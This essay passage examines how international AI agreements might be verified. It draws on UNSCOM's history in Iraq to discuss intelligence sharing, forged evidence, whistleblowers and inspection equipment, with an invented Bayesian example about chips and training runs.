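In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few resources of its own, so governments lent it experts and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane. Intelligence from several countries helped it choose which sites to visit. From 1996 UNSCOM also listened to Iraqi radio traffic to find out where officials were hiding evidence, and relied on its members' intelligence agencies to decode some of what it recorded.

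The United States used this access for its own purposes. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The equipment had intercepted Iraqi military communications for about three years without the commission's knowledge. Most of the information was useful to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

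UNSCOM could check a tip about a weapons store by visiting it, but it did not adequately check the equipment and staff that its most powerful member, the United States, had supplied. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and the reports showed that the accusation was partly true.

The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the revelations didn't drive them out. But the revelations helped to discredit UNSCOM, and the Security Council replaced it a year after the inspectors left. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, a month after the American agencies' mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

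The new commission paid its inspectors itself instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but not receive any from them. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that his teams had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. He said this had shaken him. The results were a good warning that the agencies were wrong, but the inspectors had less than four months in Iraq before the war.

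### What proposals for AI say

No international body can yet receive and investigate secret evidence about AI programmes. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it has no inspectors and covers only non-military matters.

Under MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, each member would use satellites and its other "national technical means" to monitor compliance, and promise not to interfere with those of other members. The treaty would also create an international organisation, with a division to collect information from members, protect their secrets and run confidential channels through which anyone could report violations. The draft also protects whistleblowers and provides for inspections of suspicious sites.

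Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective because these methods have worked in other fields. They think insiders could help verify claims about AI models, development practices and chip production. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes, and the other three rely on features of the chips or on devices attached to them.

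A deal between two countries, like the one in *AI 2040*, could require less intelligence sharing than a treaty with many members. Under their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own satellites and raised suspected violations in a private joint commission. A government has to share intelligence when it wants inspectors to visit a site or wants other countries to impose penalties.

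American and Chinese officials have discussed AI, but no published account of their talks appears to mention international inspectors or shared intelligence. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Reuters reported that the two sides also discussed distillation in July 2026, two months before the American agencies issued their public advisory about it.

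### Would anyone believe a rival's intelligence?

Sceptics can argue that no state would accept a rival's intelligence about AI. A government has a reason to accuse a competitor, and software leaves fewer traces than uranium. Inspectors found uranium particles in Syria nine months after the bombing, but a deleted model leaves no physical residue for them to sample.

This objection matters less if inspectors use the intelligence only to decide where to look. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is hiding chips at a particular site. A rival state sends the inspectors a tip, which it is three times as likely to do if the chips are there as if they aren't. Inspectors who visit the site have a 90% chance of finding the chips if they are there, and a 1% chance of mistaking permitted equipment for a violation if they aren't.

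A banned training run is harder to prove. Suppose the inspectors have only a company's computer logs, which would look suspicious in 40% of cases where the company had broken the rules and 10% of cases where it hadn't. The table shows how likely two governments would think a violation was after a suspicious result, if one gives the tip some weight and the other ignores it. All the numbers are invented.

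| Accusation and check | Government that gives the tip some weight | Government that ignores the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips, found on a visit | 93% | 83% |
| Banned training run, suggested by logs | 39% | 17% |

Both governments would think the state was very likely hiding chips, because most of the evidence comes from the visit. They would disagree much more about the training run. The sceptics are therefore right about software that inspectors can't examine, but not about chips and buildings. An agreement that limited things inspectors can count would be easier to enforce.

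AI also makes evidence easier to forge. The IAEA took the Iranian documents seriously partly because they were long, technically complex and consistent with one another. A language model can now produce a thousand pages of plausible emails, test results and training logs in a day. Inspectors of AI programmes would need to give less weight to documents and more to evidence that is hard to forge, such as the chips themselves or interviews with engineers.

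If a spy copied a suspect model, inspectors could test it, but the accused company might say somebody else had trained it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could test a model its owner provides on secure hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps sensitive data hidden from both. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. The method would also fail if the company handed over a harmless model and hid the dangerous one.

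The inspected state would also have reasons for distrust after what happened in Iraq. Monitoring equipment in a data centre could be close to model weights worth billions of dollars, and a foreign agency might try to use the equipment to steal them. Blix's rule about which way intelligence should flow would not prevent this. To reduce the risk, the inspectorate could bring twice as many devices as it needed and let the host country choose half of them at random to take apart. If one in ten devices contained hidden spying equipment that the host could recognise, taking apart 20 devices from a large batch would give an 88% chance of finding at least one.
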